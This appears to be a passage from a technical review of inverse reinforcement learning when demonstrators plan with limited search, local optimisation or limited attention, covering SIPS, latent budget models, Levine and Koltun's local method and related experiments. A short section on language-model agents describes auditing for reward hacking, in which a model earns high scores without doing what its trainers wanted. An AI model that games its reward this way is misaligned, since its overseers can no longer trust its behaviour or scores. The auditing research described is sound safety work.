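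SIPS inferred that the goal was blue as soon as the demonstrator turned towards the door, shortly before it used the key, and its estimate did not change afterwards. Bayesian IRL wrongly rated red the most likely goal, even after the demonstrator had used the key. After that, its estimate stayed the same because its planner could find no path to any goal.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tried plan recognition as planning, a method that makes a goal exponentially less likely the more steps the demonstrator's route takes beyond the shortest one. It had ruled out the red gem, but went back to giving all three gems equal probability once the demonstrator was stuck.

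In another maze, the demonstrator opens a door, realises that it needs a second key and turns back. At that point, SIPS switched its inferred goal from the yellow gem to the blue one. Bayesian IRL continued to favour yellow because it assumes a noisy demonstrator, which could easily have reversed an earlier move by chance.

### Agreement with human observers

To test whether people make similar inferences, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues showed a pilot group ten routes through gem mazes, six of them inefficient or failed. (They give the group's size as eight in the main text and five in the supplement.) Every six steps, participants rated how likely each gem was to be the goal. SIPS's estimates correlated at 0.89 with the average ratings, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian IRL. For the demonstrator that turned back for a key, the correlations were 0.99 for SIPS and 0.80 for Bayesian IRL.

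Alanqary and colleagues tested an extended version of the model on larger groups. In their version, the demonstrator can also take an unplanned action by mistake or temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one. The model's inferences correlated with people's at 0.87 in gem mazes (18 participants) and 0.86 in Block Words (27 participants), a task in which the demonstrator stacks lettered blocks to spell a word. The researchers chose each model's settings to maximise this correlation, but their model's advantage over the others held across most settings.

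The search budget mattered less in Block Words, where the Boltzmann model agreed closely with people even when the demonstrator had planned badly. Alanqary and colleagues suggest this is because the demonstrator needed to undo only one or two actions, which looks much like random noise. In the gem mazes, models with action noise alone matched people slightly better when the demonstrator had slipped, but much worse when it had failed to plan ahead.

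These correlations measure how closely a model's inferences resemble people's. They don't measure accuracy, because people and the model can infer the same wrong goal if both rely on the same mistaken assumption about how planning works.

### Accuracy when the true goal is known

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also measured how often SIPS found the true goal, which is direct evidence about the inferred reward. Their tasks were gem mazes, Block Words, a taxi delivering a passenger, and an attacker targeting up to ten computer servers. One version of Bayesian IRL estimated the values of randomly sampled situations. An oracle version was given the demonstrators' routes in advance and calculated values only for situations along them, which would be impossible while a demonstrator was still acting.

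The table gives the results after three quarters of each route.

| Task | Possible goals | SIPS: true goal ranked first | Bayesian IRL: ranked first | Oracle: ranked first | SIPS: probability of true goal | Oracle: probability of true goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Gem mazes | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Block Words | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% | 0.90 | 0.45 |
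| Server attacks | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% | 0.87 | 0.53 |

The ordinary version of Bayesian IRL did no better than chance in the gem mazes and the server task. This result is only weak evidence about its model of the demonstrator, because the method had not finished calculating the values it needed. Even without finishing, it took an average of 154 seconds per step in the gem mazes, compared with 0.86 for SIPS and 7 for the oracle.

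The oracle is a fairer test of the Boltzmann model. By this stage it ranked the true goal first more often than SIPS did in all four tasks. SIPS had been ahead in three of them after the first quarter of the route. It also gave the true goal a higher probability in every task except the taxi one.

Plan recognition as planning was usually even more accurate, but it needed up to 30 times as much computation as SIPS. On inefficient routes, it ranked the true goal first 83% of the time in gem mazes and 100% in the other three tasks, while SIPS's scores ranged from 67% to 97%. SIPS also had an advantage on these routes, because its own simulated demonstrator had produced them with the same settings.

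In most of the tasks, a demonstrator could not get permanently stuck. When the goal stays reachable, a model that assumes nearly efficient routes can identify it at least as well as one with a search budget. SIPS has a clear advantage on failed plans, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues illustrate this with only a few selected examples.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested SIPS on routes planned by people instead of its simulated demonstrator. Five people were assigned goals and each made 30 attempts across the gem mazes and Block Words. SIPS ranked the assigned goal first in 79% of cases in the gem mazes, where chance is 33%, and in 73% of cases in Block Words, where chance is 20%. Tests on human planning with known goals are rare in this field, but they report no other method's score on the same routes, so we cannot tell whether the search budget helped.

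SIPS's accuracy depended on how the demonstrator estimated its distance to the goal. In Block Words, accuracy fell from 87% to 43% when the simulated demonstrator used a crude estimate that only counted unfinished parts of the goal. Building the same estimate into SIPS's model of the demonstrator did not help, and accuracy was 37%. A demonstrator with so little guidance searches almost at random, so its behaviour is weak evidence of its goal under any model.

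### Inferring the budget as well as the reward

SIPS's creators set the distribution of budgets themselves. Jacob and colleagues instead infer it from behaviour along with the reward, using what they call a latent inference budget model. The probability of an action a in state s is

P(a | s) = Σ over b of p(b | η) × π(a | s; R, b)

Here b is the budget, and π(a | s; R, b) is the probability that a planner with reward R chooses a after running for b steps. The parameters η determine how often the demonstrator uses each budget. We sum over b because the learner sees the action but not the budget used to choose it.

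The learner looks for the R and η that make the observed actions most probable. It can fit a separate η for each person or group while assuming that everyone has the same reward. If everyone in the corridor wants the same prizes, the people who search further provide most of the information about the distant prize.

This model draws a new budget for every action, unlike SIPS, which follows each plan until the plan runs out. It can still predict consistent mistakes, because a person whose η favours small budgets will repeatedly overlook the same option.

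Calculating the sum could be slow, since the learner has to simulate the planner at every possible budget. Separate runs with budgets from 1 to 100 would take 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 steps. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by using anytime algorithms, which can stop at any point and still give an answer. By their definition, an anytime algorithm produces a series of intermediate results, each computed from the last in constant time and each enough to choose an action. One run of 100 steps then gives the answers for all 100 budgets.

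Many planning methods meet this definition. For example, in a search that spreads outwards through a maze, the intermediate result is the set of squares reached so far. Searching one step further only requires adding their unexplored neighbours.

### Mazes, colours and chess

Jacob and colleagues tested their model on three tasks. The "alternative" in the table is a model that fits a noise parameter (an exploration parameter in chess) instead of a budget.

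| Prediction | No search | Alternative | Fitted budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves in a maze | 5% | 20% | 44% |
| Speaker's colour, players grouped by skill | 83.3% | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Speaker's colour, rounds grouped by difficulty | 83.3% | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| Chess moves, players grouped by rating | 42.06% | 43.77% | 44.17% |

The mazes had five exits with different rewards, and the five simulated demonstrators had search budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps. Each demonstrator searched to its limit, scored the squares there by a rough average of the exits' rewards, weighted toward nearer exits, and chose its move by a Boltzmann rule. The same model generated the data and was fitted to it, so this test mainly shows that the fitting procedure works.

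The 24-point difference is also partly due to the fitted Boltzmann model's poor performance. It was right less often than a random guess among the four directions, which would be right 25% of the time. The model valued a move by the best exit reachable after it, with no penalty for a longer route, so many moves would have the same value in a maze where the demonstrator can turn back.

The fitted model recovered the five budgets almost perfectly. Jacob and colleagues conclude that its remaining mistakes in predicting moves came entirely from errors in the inferred rewards. They knew the true rewards of the exits but did not report how large those errors were or whether the Boltzmann model's errors were larger. The experiment shows that a learner can recover a demonstrator's budget, but it does not show that doing so makes the inferred reward more accurate.

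The colour task used records of a game in which a speaker describes one of three colours and a listener has to pick it out. A speaker might call a purple patch "blue" if another patch is a better match for "purple". The budget is the number of rounds of reasoning about the other player. A speaker with a budget of zero uses the literal description, and one with a budget of one considers how a literal-minded listener would interpret a description.

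The learner had to infer which colour the speaker meant, a judgement about intent for which the researchers knew the correct answer. Fitting a budget made almost no difference when they grouped players by skill, and it did worse than assuming no reasoning when they grouped rounds by difficulty. A second test, predicting which colour the listener picked, gave a similar pattern, with a gain of 0.8 points when grouping by skill and a loss of 0.6 when grouping by difficulty.

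Even so, the fitted budgets were plausible. In the fitted model, speakers reasoned about the listener only in the hardest rounds, and the weakest players were entirely literal while stronger ones were only partly so. The fitted noise parameters showed no such clear pattern, although they predicted the speaker's colour about as well.

For chess, the planner was Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly follows a promising line of moves, evaluates the resulting position and updates its estimates of the earlier moves. The budget is the number of repetitions. The alternative model varied how strongly the search relied on its initial estimate of each move. The fitted budget led by 0.4 percentage points, or about 48 of the 12,040 test moves.

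The inferred budgets were larger for higher-rated players, against stronger opponents and in games with more time. The search model included neither ratings nor clocks, so this pattern is good evidence that the budgets reflect how much players think. The alternative model's parameter showed a similar but weaker trend.

Jacob and colleagues assumed that every chess player wants to win, so their work does not test whether a search budget helps to infer what a player wants. They trained a single network to evaluate positions, using about six million moves from many players, and left it unchanged while they fitted the budgets. In this model, a player who sacrificed pieces for fun would look like one who does not search very far.

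### Outside evidence about effort

Chess clocks could help distinguish a small search budget from an unusual preference, because they give evidence of effort that doesn't depend on the moves. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes Allie, a program that predicts how long a person would think about each position and searches more when the predicted time is longer.

*Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) compares two models that imitate human moves, only one of which takes the clock into account. It uses centipawn loss, which measures how much a move worsens the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn. When players were critically short of time, the model without a clock had an average loss 14.9 centipawns lower than the human average, while the model with a clock was within 1.4 centipawns of it. People took 1.2 seconds per move in these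 positions, but the model without a clock predicted 3.1 seconds. These results concern prediction, but a learner that infers rewards could also use the clock, by giving less weight to what a player overlooked in a hurry.

Where no clock is available, researchers can choose tasks that reveal the limits more clearly. Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, rank tasks by how much each should reduce uncertainty about a person's planning horizon and memory. In their simulated task, the demonstrator pays to reveal rewards in a branching tree before choosing a path, so part of its search is visible. No tree was best by every measure they used. They gave the learner the rewards. Inferring rewards and limits together would require tasks informative about both.

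*More Than Irrational* (2025) infers a person's memory limit while they are still acting, using particle filters similar to those in SIPS. It assumes that the learner knows what kind of memory limit the person has and needs only to find its size. Models with a search budget make a similar assumption about how the demonstrator searches. If the corridor demonstrator examined the right side first, a learner that assumed a nearest-first search could fit a budget and still be wrong about what the demonstrator had seen.

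### Successors to Sequential Inverse Plan Search

Several newer systems still model planning in short bursts but return to Boltzmann noise in the final choice of action. One, described in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024), is an assistant that interprets ambiguous instructions, such as "Can you pass me the red key?", by inferring the speaker's goal. It estimates action values by searching around the current state and improves the estimates as the person moves. It then models the person as choosing actions by the usual Boltzmann rule. The limited search mainly saves the assistant computation, and the model has no random budget to represent how early the person might have stopped planning.

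Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, extend SIPS from goals to graded rewards, beliefs and the costs of actions. A language model writes the planner's environment model from a description of the situation. In one test, the system estimates the cost of crossing each type of terrain and the value of each package from the movements of an astronaut collecting packages. It again models the astronaut's actions as Boltzmann-rational. Ying and colleagues scored the estimates by their correlation with people's judgements, so the results do not show how accurate the inferred rewards are.

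*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) comes closer to testing whether the inferred intent is useful. A robot watches one to three demonstrations of a task, such as putting utensils in a pot upright and in order of size. A vision-language model generates short programs that might describe the task, and a planner scores each one by how sensible the demonstration would be if that program were the goal. The robot then carries out the highest-scoring program with new objects in a new layout.

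The method raised the success rate by 34 percentage points after one demonstration and 28 after three, compared with methods that used a vision-language model without this scoring. The planner's computing budget limits the robot's planning, not the demonstrator's. The method models the demonstrator's mistakes as Boltzmann noise, both in the choice of plan and in the movements that carry it out. The gain is therefore evidence for inferring intent with a planner, but it does not show that modelling a demonstrator who stops searching early helps.

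SIPS was also limited by its fixed list of goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) removes this limitation for a version of Block Words in which the observer does not know the possible words in advance. Here the observer, rather than the demonstrator, has limited computation. The model generates candidate words from the letters already stacked together, then uses inverse planning to check which ones explain the moves. It was about as accurate as exact inference over hundreds of goals, using a fraction of the computation. Like people, it also tended to be misled by early letters that suggested the wrong word.

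### Goals of language-model agents

Language model agents can also pursue a goal badly, so the same problem arises when researchers try to infer their goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that the assumptions behind IRL are unlikely to hold for these agents. It looks inside the model for information about the environment and the agent's plan while the agent navigates, without assuming a particular form of reward.

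*IR³* (2026) uses IRL to audit language models after training. It reconstructs the objective that a model learned from human feedback, then searches the reconstructed reward for features linked to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its trainers wanted. As in the corridor example, if the model failed to find a better answer, the audit could wrongly infer that it preferred the answer it gave.

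Reading a model's plan directly would avoid part of this problem. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) finds a representation of the next sub-goal in a small set of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. The researchers gave a model coding problems with several sub-tasks. When they copied the representation into a problem in another programming language, the model performed the same operation with different code, which shows that the representation influences the model's behavior. For the demonstrator with the wasted key, reading the plan might reveal that it intended to open the first door, but an observer would still have to work out which gem the demonstrator wanted.

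## Local optimisers and options never considered

A local optimiser starts from some plan, tries small changes, keeps any that help, and stops when none do. A demonstrator that searches this way can miss the best plan even when it has plenty of time.

Suppose a commuter leaves for work at 7:00 and wonders whether another time would be better. The table shows how much the commuter would value each departure time.

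| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departure | 7:00 | 7:10 | 7:20 | 7:30 | 7:40 | 7:50 | 8:00 | 8:10 |
| Value | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 5 |

The commuter tries 7:10 and likes it better, tries 7:20 and likes it less, and settles on 7:10. The best time is 8:00, but reaching it in ten-minute changes would mean first accepting several departures worse than 7:10. If each later departure were slightly better than the one before, the commuter would reach 8:00 through the same small changes, despite the distance.

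A learner that assumes global optimality, meaning that the demonstrator chose the best of all plans, infers that 7:10 is at least as good as 8:00. An assistant that then sets the alarm for 7:10 incurs a regret of 5. A learner that assumes only local optimality infers that 7:10 is at least as good as the times just before and after it, but infers nothing about 8:00. If the commuter can leave at any minute, local optimality means that the reward curve has zero slope at 7:10 and bends downwards there.

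The outcome also depends on where the search starts. A second commuter with the same tastes, who used to leave at 8:10, would settle on 8:00. A learner that assumes both commuters found the global optimum, and knows that they share a reward, must conclude that 7:10 and 8:00 are equally good.

### Slope and curvature around a demonstration

Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, turned the local reading into a method for continuous tasks such as driving. (Inverse optimal control is another name for IRL.) They start from maximum-entropy IRL, in which the probability of a sequence of actions u depends on its total reward r(u):

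P(u) = exp(r(u)) / ∫ exp(r(ũ)) dũ

The integral covers every alternative sequence ũ, so for the commuter it includes leaving at 8:00. Levine and Koltun replace the reward inside the integral with a second-order expansion, a parabola that matches the reward's slope and curvature at the demonstration:

r(ũ) ≈ r(u) + gᵀ(ũ − u) + ½ (ũ − u)ᵀH(ũ − u)

Here g is the gradient, which holds the slope in each direction, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature. The exponential of a downward parabola is a bell curve, and the area under a bell curve has an exact formula. The log-probability of the demonstration becomes

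log P(u) ≈ ½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log |−H| − (d/2) log 2π

where d is the number of action variables. Near a peak, the term with g is negative unless the slope is zero, so it counts against any reward under which a small change would have helped. The term with |−H| favours rewards that make the peak sharp. The learner searches for the reward with the highest total. If its current guess puts the demonstration in a valley, the formula breaks down, so Levine and Koltun add an artificial reward that bends downwards everywhere and gradually reduce its weight to zero.

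The reward of the demonstration, r(u), cancels out, so the formula depends only on the reward's slopes and curvatures. In one dimension, the best-fitting curvature is 1 divided by the average squared distance from the peak. If one commuter's departures vary around 7:10 with a standard deviation of 0.58 positions, or just under six minutes, the inferred curvature is about 3. If the other's vary around 8:00 with a standard deviation of 0.35 positions, it is about 8.

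To turn these curvatures into heights, the learner needs an assumption about the reward's overall shape. Suppose it models the reward as a sum of bell-shaped bumps that are each one position wide. The curvature at the top of such a bump equals its height, so the learner correctly infers heights of 3 and 8. A bump of the same height and twice the width has a quarter of the curvature, so if the peak at 8:00 were that broad, the learner would infer a height of 2 and rank the two times in the wrong order. If it had watched only the first commuter, it would have no evidence about the height of the second peak.

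### Cheaper computation and weaker demands

One of Levine and Koltun's two motives was computational. Maximum-entropy IRL has to plan for the whole environment every time it adjusts the reward, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a state. The local formula needs only derivatives along the demonstrated path, and a version that approximates the system's dynamics as linear takes time proportional to the path's length.

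The other motive was that people often find only locally optimal demonstrations easier to give. Levine and Koltun's example is a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly on a poor route.

Levine and Koltun's navigation experiment tested this second motive. A simulated demonstrator moved across a plane with a rewarding area in the centre and four areas to avoid. In one condition its paths were globally optimal. In the other, it started with a random path and improved it by small changes until it reached a local optimum. Levine and Koltun then planned globally optimal paths from 32 new starting points under each inferred reward and measured their regret, so the regret reflects the quality of the inferred reward.

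With locally optimal demonstrations, the local method converged to the correct policy as the number of examples grew, but maximum-entropy IRL did not. Part of the difference may come from the coarse grid that maximum-entropy IRL needed for planning. The test also suited the local method, because the demonstrator was a local optimiser and one version of the learner had features that could express the true reward exactly.

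In a test on a simulated two-link robot arm, all the demonstrations were globally optimal, so the test bears only on computation. The local method again inferred better rewards, which Levine and Koltun attribute partly to errors introduced by the grid. With more than two links, the grid became too large to use.

They also fitted rewards to recordings of people driving a simulated car in three styles. For aggressive driving, paths planned with the inferred reward averaged 158.1 km/h, compared with 158.2 km/h in recordings the learner had not seen. For tailgating, the planned paths averaged 97.5 km/h and the recordings 115.3 km/h. Nobody knew these drivers' true rewards, so the comparison measures only how closely the behaviour matched.

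### What a local reading gives up

Levine and Koltun call local optimality "strictly less restrictive" than global optimality. With a smooth reward and no limits on the actions, every global optimum is also a local one, so the local assumption never rules out a true reward that the global assumption would keep. But it also rules out fewer wrong rewards. If the commuter had compared all eight times, choosing 7:10 would be evidence that the commuter did not prefer 8:00, and the local method would not use it. Levine and Koltun acknowledge that methods assuming global optimality get more information from each demonstration when the assumption holds. A researcher who adopts the local method only for its speed also loses this information.

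Many driving choices are between manoeuvres that small changes cannot turn into one another. A merging driver can yield to another car or go first, but the manoeuvres in between may end in a collision. *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) compared the local method with one that generates a range of whole alternative manoeuvres. Both methods learned from recordings of real drivers at roundabouts.

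| Measure on unseen trips | Local method | Alternative manoeuvres |
|---|---|---|
| Average position error, driving freely | 0.23 m | 0.21 m |
| Average position error, merging | 0.14 m | 0.066 m |
| Log-likelihood, driving freely | −662 | −239 |
| Log-likelihood, merging | −595 | −516 |
| Training time | 60–90 minutes | 5–6 minutes |

The gap in position error between the new method and the local one is much larger for merging than for free driving, which fits the idea that alternatives matter most when drivers face distinct choices. The gap in log-likelihood is larger for free driving, which is evidence against that idea. The log-likelihoods are also biased towards the new method, because Wu and colleagues calculated them over alternatives generated by its own sampler. The local method was also sensitive to noisy data and to the choice of features. These results measure how well each method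 predicted driving, so they don't establish which came closer to what the drivers cared about.

A model can also combine the two assumptions. *Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) models discrete decisions separately and uses Levine and Koltun's approximation for the continuous motion that carries them out.

Local optimality remains a working assumption in robotics. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) uses it to infer unknown constraints. A demonstrator may stop improving a plan because a constraint blocks the next change, so the slope of the objective need not be zero at that point. The paper therefore uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which allow a nonzero slope only where constraints block the small changes that would improve the plan.

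### When the learner assumes the wrong options

The commuter tried three departure times, 7:00, 7:10 and 7:20. A learner that knew this and compared 7:10 only with the other two would avoid the false conclusion about 8:00 without needing slopes or curvatures. The learner's error about a local optimiser is one case of what Freedman and colleagues call choice set misspecification, in which the learner is wrong about the options a person chose from. Another is wrongly including options beyond the person's planning horizon.

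The person chooses from one set of options, but the robot uses a different set in the denominator of the Boltzmann rule. If the person picks something outside the robot's set, the robot can detect the mistake and should fall back on a safe default. Freedman and colleagues study the harder cases, in which the choice is in the robot's set. They classify these by how the two sets overlap and by whether the person considered the best available option. For each class, they drew 24 random pairs of sets across their gridworlds and measured regret against a robot that knew the person's true options.

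| Robot's assumed set, compared with the person's | Person considered the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Yes | 0.04 |
| Larger | Yes | −0.04 |
| Partly overlapping | Yes | −0.001 |
| Larger | No | 0.23 |
| Partly overlapping | No | 2.06 |

Regret can be negative here because assuming the wrong set sometimes leads the robot to a better reward by accident. Suppose the person would make the same choice from either of two sets. If the robot loses by assuming the first set when the person used the second, it gains exactly as much by assuming the second when the person used the first, which is why the figures 0.04 and −0.04 are equal and opposite. Freedman and colleagues prove that regret therefore averages zero if both cases are equally likely.

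Limited search tends to make the learner's set of options too large, because a learner that assumes full search includes the options the person missed as well as those they considered. In these simulations, the extra options were harmless on average when the person had found the best option, but harmful when they had not. The commuter and the demonstrator who overlooks the large prize in the corridor both missed the best option, so they are examples of the harmful case.

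An overly large set also tended to make the robot less confident than it should have been, but its regret could still be high. In the simulation where the person considered only routes that end at the goal, the robot was underconfident and had a regret of 0.67. The average of 0.23 may also be a poor guide to people's real oversights, because the sets were random.

### Modelling what a driver ignores

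A learner could instead model how people come to overlook things. Banerjee and colleagues, whose simulated driver failed to notice ice, call this attention-aware inverse planning. Their driver first picks a construal, a simplified picture of the road that contains only some of its objects, and then plans perfectly within it. The probability of a construal C is proportional to

exp( V(C) − |C| + Σ λᵢ nᵢ(C) )

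V(C) is the reward the driver would actually get on average from acting on that picture, |C| is the number of objects in it, and nᵢ(C) is the number of objects of type i. The weight λᵢ is a bias towards noticing that type, or towards ignoring it if the weight is negative.

Suppose noticing a patch of ice would raise a driver's expected reward by 12 but carries a penalty of 1. Without any bias, the odds that the driver notices it are e¹¹, or about 60,000 to 1. With a bias of −10, the odds fall to e¹, or about 2.7 to 1, and the driver misses the ice on about a quarter of trips.

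V(C) already accounts for the dangers that the driver leaves out, so a driver who calculated it would have to examine the same objects they then ignore. The formula is more believable as a description of habits learned from experience. Banerjee and colleagues suggest, for instance, that someone used to driving in North Dakota may have learned to look for ice.

The learner infers the biases by summing the probability of the observed driving over all possible construals and finding the weights that maximise this sum. In a small grid, Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with random biases and observed 125 trips by each. The learner recovered the biases about cones and ice better than the bias about parked cars. Hitting a cone carries a penalty of 10, while hitting a parked car carries a penalty of 100 and ends the trip before the driver can receive the reward of 100 for reaching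 the goal. Noticing a parked car in the way is therefore so valuable that drivers with different biases all do it, which leaves the learner little evidence to tell them apart.

Banerjee and colleagues then used ten traffic scenes recorded by the driverless-car company Waymo. Computing a separate plan for every construal would have been slow, so they hid vehicles from a single driving program they had trained in advance. Each simulated driver attended to only one other vehicle, chosen partly by biases about its direction and relative motion. The learner recovered the biases of 215 such drivers and needed about 12 minutes of driving from each.

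The experiments used real traffic but simulated drivers, each of whom kept the same construal for a whole trip. The learner was also given the reward, so the experiments test whether it can infer attention, but not whether doing so makes the inferred reward more accurate.

### Inferring attention and reward together

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, come closer to that question. In their example, Alice prefers a bakery inside a courtyard to a fast-food restaurant. She can reach the bakery only through an unlocked building, doesn't know that it is unlocked, and buys her coffee at the restaurant. Their learner considers pairs of explanations, each combining a reward R with a map T̃ that the person might be planning on:

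P(R, T̃ | behaviour) is proportional to P(behaviour | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

The test mazes had a pink goal and a yellow goal, and some of their walls had passable notches. One simulated demonstrator preferred pink but mistook every notch for solid wall. It could find a route to the pink goal in only one of three mazes, and went to the yellow goal in the other two. A learner that inferred only the reward concluded with high confidence that the demonstrator preferred yellow. The joint learner correctly inferred that it preferred pink.

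The demonstrator's choice in the maze with the open route rules out a preference for yellow, because a demonstrator who preferred yellow would have gone to yellow there too. Only 70% of 100 participants identified the preferred goal in this case, compared with at least 98% in each of three other cases.

This is direct evidence that modelling attention can correct an inferred reward, though on a very small problem. The learner considered only two goals and two ways of seeing the walls, one of which was exactly right. Rane and colleagues note that real situations contain far more features that someone might overlook. A learner that could assume any option had gone unnoticed would never have to infer from a choice that the demonstrator had rejected the alternatives.

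### Telling unnoticed from unwanted

Economists can use changes in the options to help separate attention from preference. Suppose the shopper who bought the flashy pack of peanuts looks at other packs only when that pack's price goes up. If shoppers compared both packs every time, raising the flashy pack's price by ten cents would move as many of them to the plain pack as cutting the plain pack's price by ten cents. But shoppers who haven't noticed the plain pack won't respond to a cut in its price. Abaluck and Adams (2017), in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, use such asymmetries to estimate how likely people are to consider each option. In a laboratory experiment, they recovered both preferences and consideration probabilities from the final choices alone.

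Without such variation, more data may not help. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) studies people who compare pairs of answers from a language model. They see both answers but may not notice the difference that matters. The usual model is the Boltzmann rule for two options, in which the log-odds of preferring one answer equal its advantage in reward times a fixed multiplier. Near-even votes then imply nearly equal rewards, even if the difference is large but hard to spot. Xing lets the multiplier vary from pair to pair with people's attention.

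Suppose answers A, B and C are truly worth 2, 1 and 0. People examine B and C closely and prefer B to C with log-odds of 0.5. They pay less attention to the other pairs, and prefer A to B and A to C with log-odds of only 0.1. The majority prefers the better answer in every pair. But if the learner sees the three pairs equally often, the rewards that fit best are about 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C. The learner ranks B first, and collecting more votes on the same pairs would not change this.

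The votes in this example are inconsistent with a single reward for each answer. If each answer had one, the log-odds for A over B and for B over C should add up to the log-odds for A over C, but 0.1 + 0.5 is not 0.1. Xing found more inconsistencies of this kind than chance would explain in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Uneven attention or differences in voters' tastes could cause them. Xing also proves that the cause cannot be determined from the votes alone, since any set of rewards will fit them perfectly given a suitable pattern of attention and default preferences.

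Choosing better pairs of options for people to compare can help only if the questions also change what people notice. Merker and colleagues designed a robot that does this by naming the neglected feature before it asks for another demonstration.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

Someone who has not yet found the best plan may still be looking for it. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) reports simulations of demonstrators who improve by trial and error in a small gridworld with 25 possible rewards. An algorithm that treated them as having a fixed policy gave the true reward a probability barely above the initial 4%, even after 181 demonstrations. Modelling them as learning worked much better, often even when the algorithm had the wrong setting for how they learn. Changes in behaviour can be informative. If two buttons each produce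 an apple or a banana at random, a steady preference for one button reveals nothing about which fruit someone likes, but a person who presses a button again after getting an apple and switches after a banana probably likes apples. A demonstrator stuck at a local optimum stops providing such evidence. The commuter who leaves at 7:10 every day looks just like someone who has found the best time, unless the observer also watched the first week and saw that the commuter never tried 8:00.

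## How far ahead people plan in experiments

In a laboratory task, the experimenter sets the payoffs and can study how people plan without having to infer what they want. The payoffs may not capture everything participants care about, since some may also want to finish early or may especially dislike losing points. But when the main reward is fixed, consistent mistakes are evidence about how people plan. These mistakes suggest that a single cutoff on how far people look ahead, like the corridor demonstrator's three steps, is too simple.

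### Large losses cut the search short

In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) asked 46 people to move between six states using two buttons. Each move earned 140 points, earned 20, lost 20, or lost a larger amount, which was 70, 100 or 140 depending on the group. Participants made two to eight moves per trial and tried to finish with the highest total. Eight moves allow 256 sequences, too many to check one by one.

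A model that evaluated every sequence to the end predicted the action people took 77% of the time. A second model had a fixed probability of stopping its search after each move, and if it stopped, it counted all later gains and losses as zero. On average, this works like exponential discounting. With a stopping probability of 0.1, a reward k steps further on has a weight of 0.9ᵏ. A third model, with one stopping probability after large losses and another after all other moves, explained the choices better than the second, even after a penalty for its extra parameter. In the best-fitting version, the stopping probability was higher after large losses for 40 of the 46 people.

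Suppose the search stops with probability 0.5 after a large loss and 0.1 after any other move. A loss of 100 followed by a gain of 140 then seems worth −100 + 0.5 × 140 = −30, when it is actually worth 40. A loss of 20 followed by the same gain seems worth −20 + 0.9 × 140 = 106, so no single discount factor produces both values.

If the search always stopped at the large loss, the person would value the first path at −100. A learner that assumed full planning could reproduce this value only by treating the loss of 100 as a loss of 240. It would therefore mistake the person's failure to search past the loss for extreme loss aversion.

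Huys and colleagues tested this alternative by fitting a model that planned fully but could give each payoff its own subjective value, and it explained the choices poorly. In the corridor, a learner that assumed full planning could fit the choices perfectly with a wrong reward. The results probably differ because these participants faced many combinations of starting state and number of moves, and no single set of distorted payoffs could explain their choices across all of them. Some aversion to losses may remain, since the largest loss counted about 1.4 times as much as a gain of the same size when the model allowed for both pruning and subjective payoffs.

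People kept pruning even when it lowered their total. The group facing a large loss of 140 always had an equally good route that avoided it, but for the group facing a loss of 70, avoiding it often meant giving up a good total. Yet the model fits showed no evidence that the groups pruned differently, which suggests that pruning is a reflex rather than a calculated way to save effort. Each group had only 15 or 16 people, so a small difference could have gone unnoticed.

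### Learned values beyond the cutoff

People who stop searching may still have some idea of what comes next. *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum* (Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues, 2016) tested this with two choices in a row. The first led to one of two intermediate states, and the second led from there to one of four end states, only one of which held a reward. Each choice had its usual result 70% of the time. The reward stayed put for about five trials and then moved.

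Suppose the first choice has its usual result, the second has an unusual one, and the person finds the reward. A full planner switches their first choice on the next trial, because the other intermediate state leads more reliably to the end state where the reward was. Someone who plans one step ahead and then relies on learned values repeats the first choice, because the intermediate state it usually leads to has just led to a reward. A person acting purely from habit repeats any first choice that was followed by a reward, even if that choice had an unusual result.

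Fifteen people had 2 seconds for each response and another 15 had 0.7 seconds. In both groups, a mixture of full planning and one-step planning with learned values explained the first-stage choices best. The group with less time relied more on learned values. One-step planning that assigned no value to later stages could not explain the results, because the first stage never gave a reward and both choices would have seemed worthless.

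A demonstrator model therefore needs to include these learned values, which can be out of date. A corridor demonstrator that has often found the large prize at the right-hand end may keep going right for a few trips after the prize is gone. A learner that assumed a three-step cutoff without learned values would have to assign reward to the empty squares to account for those trips.

### Searching where it is likely to help

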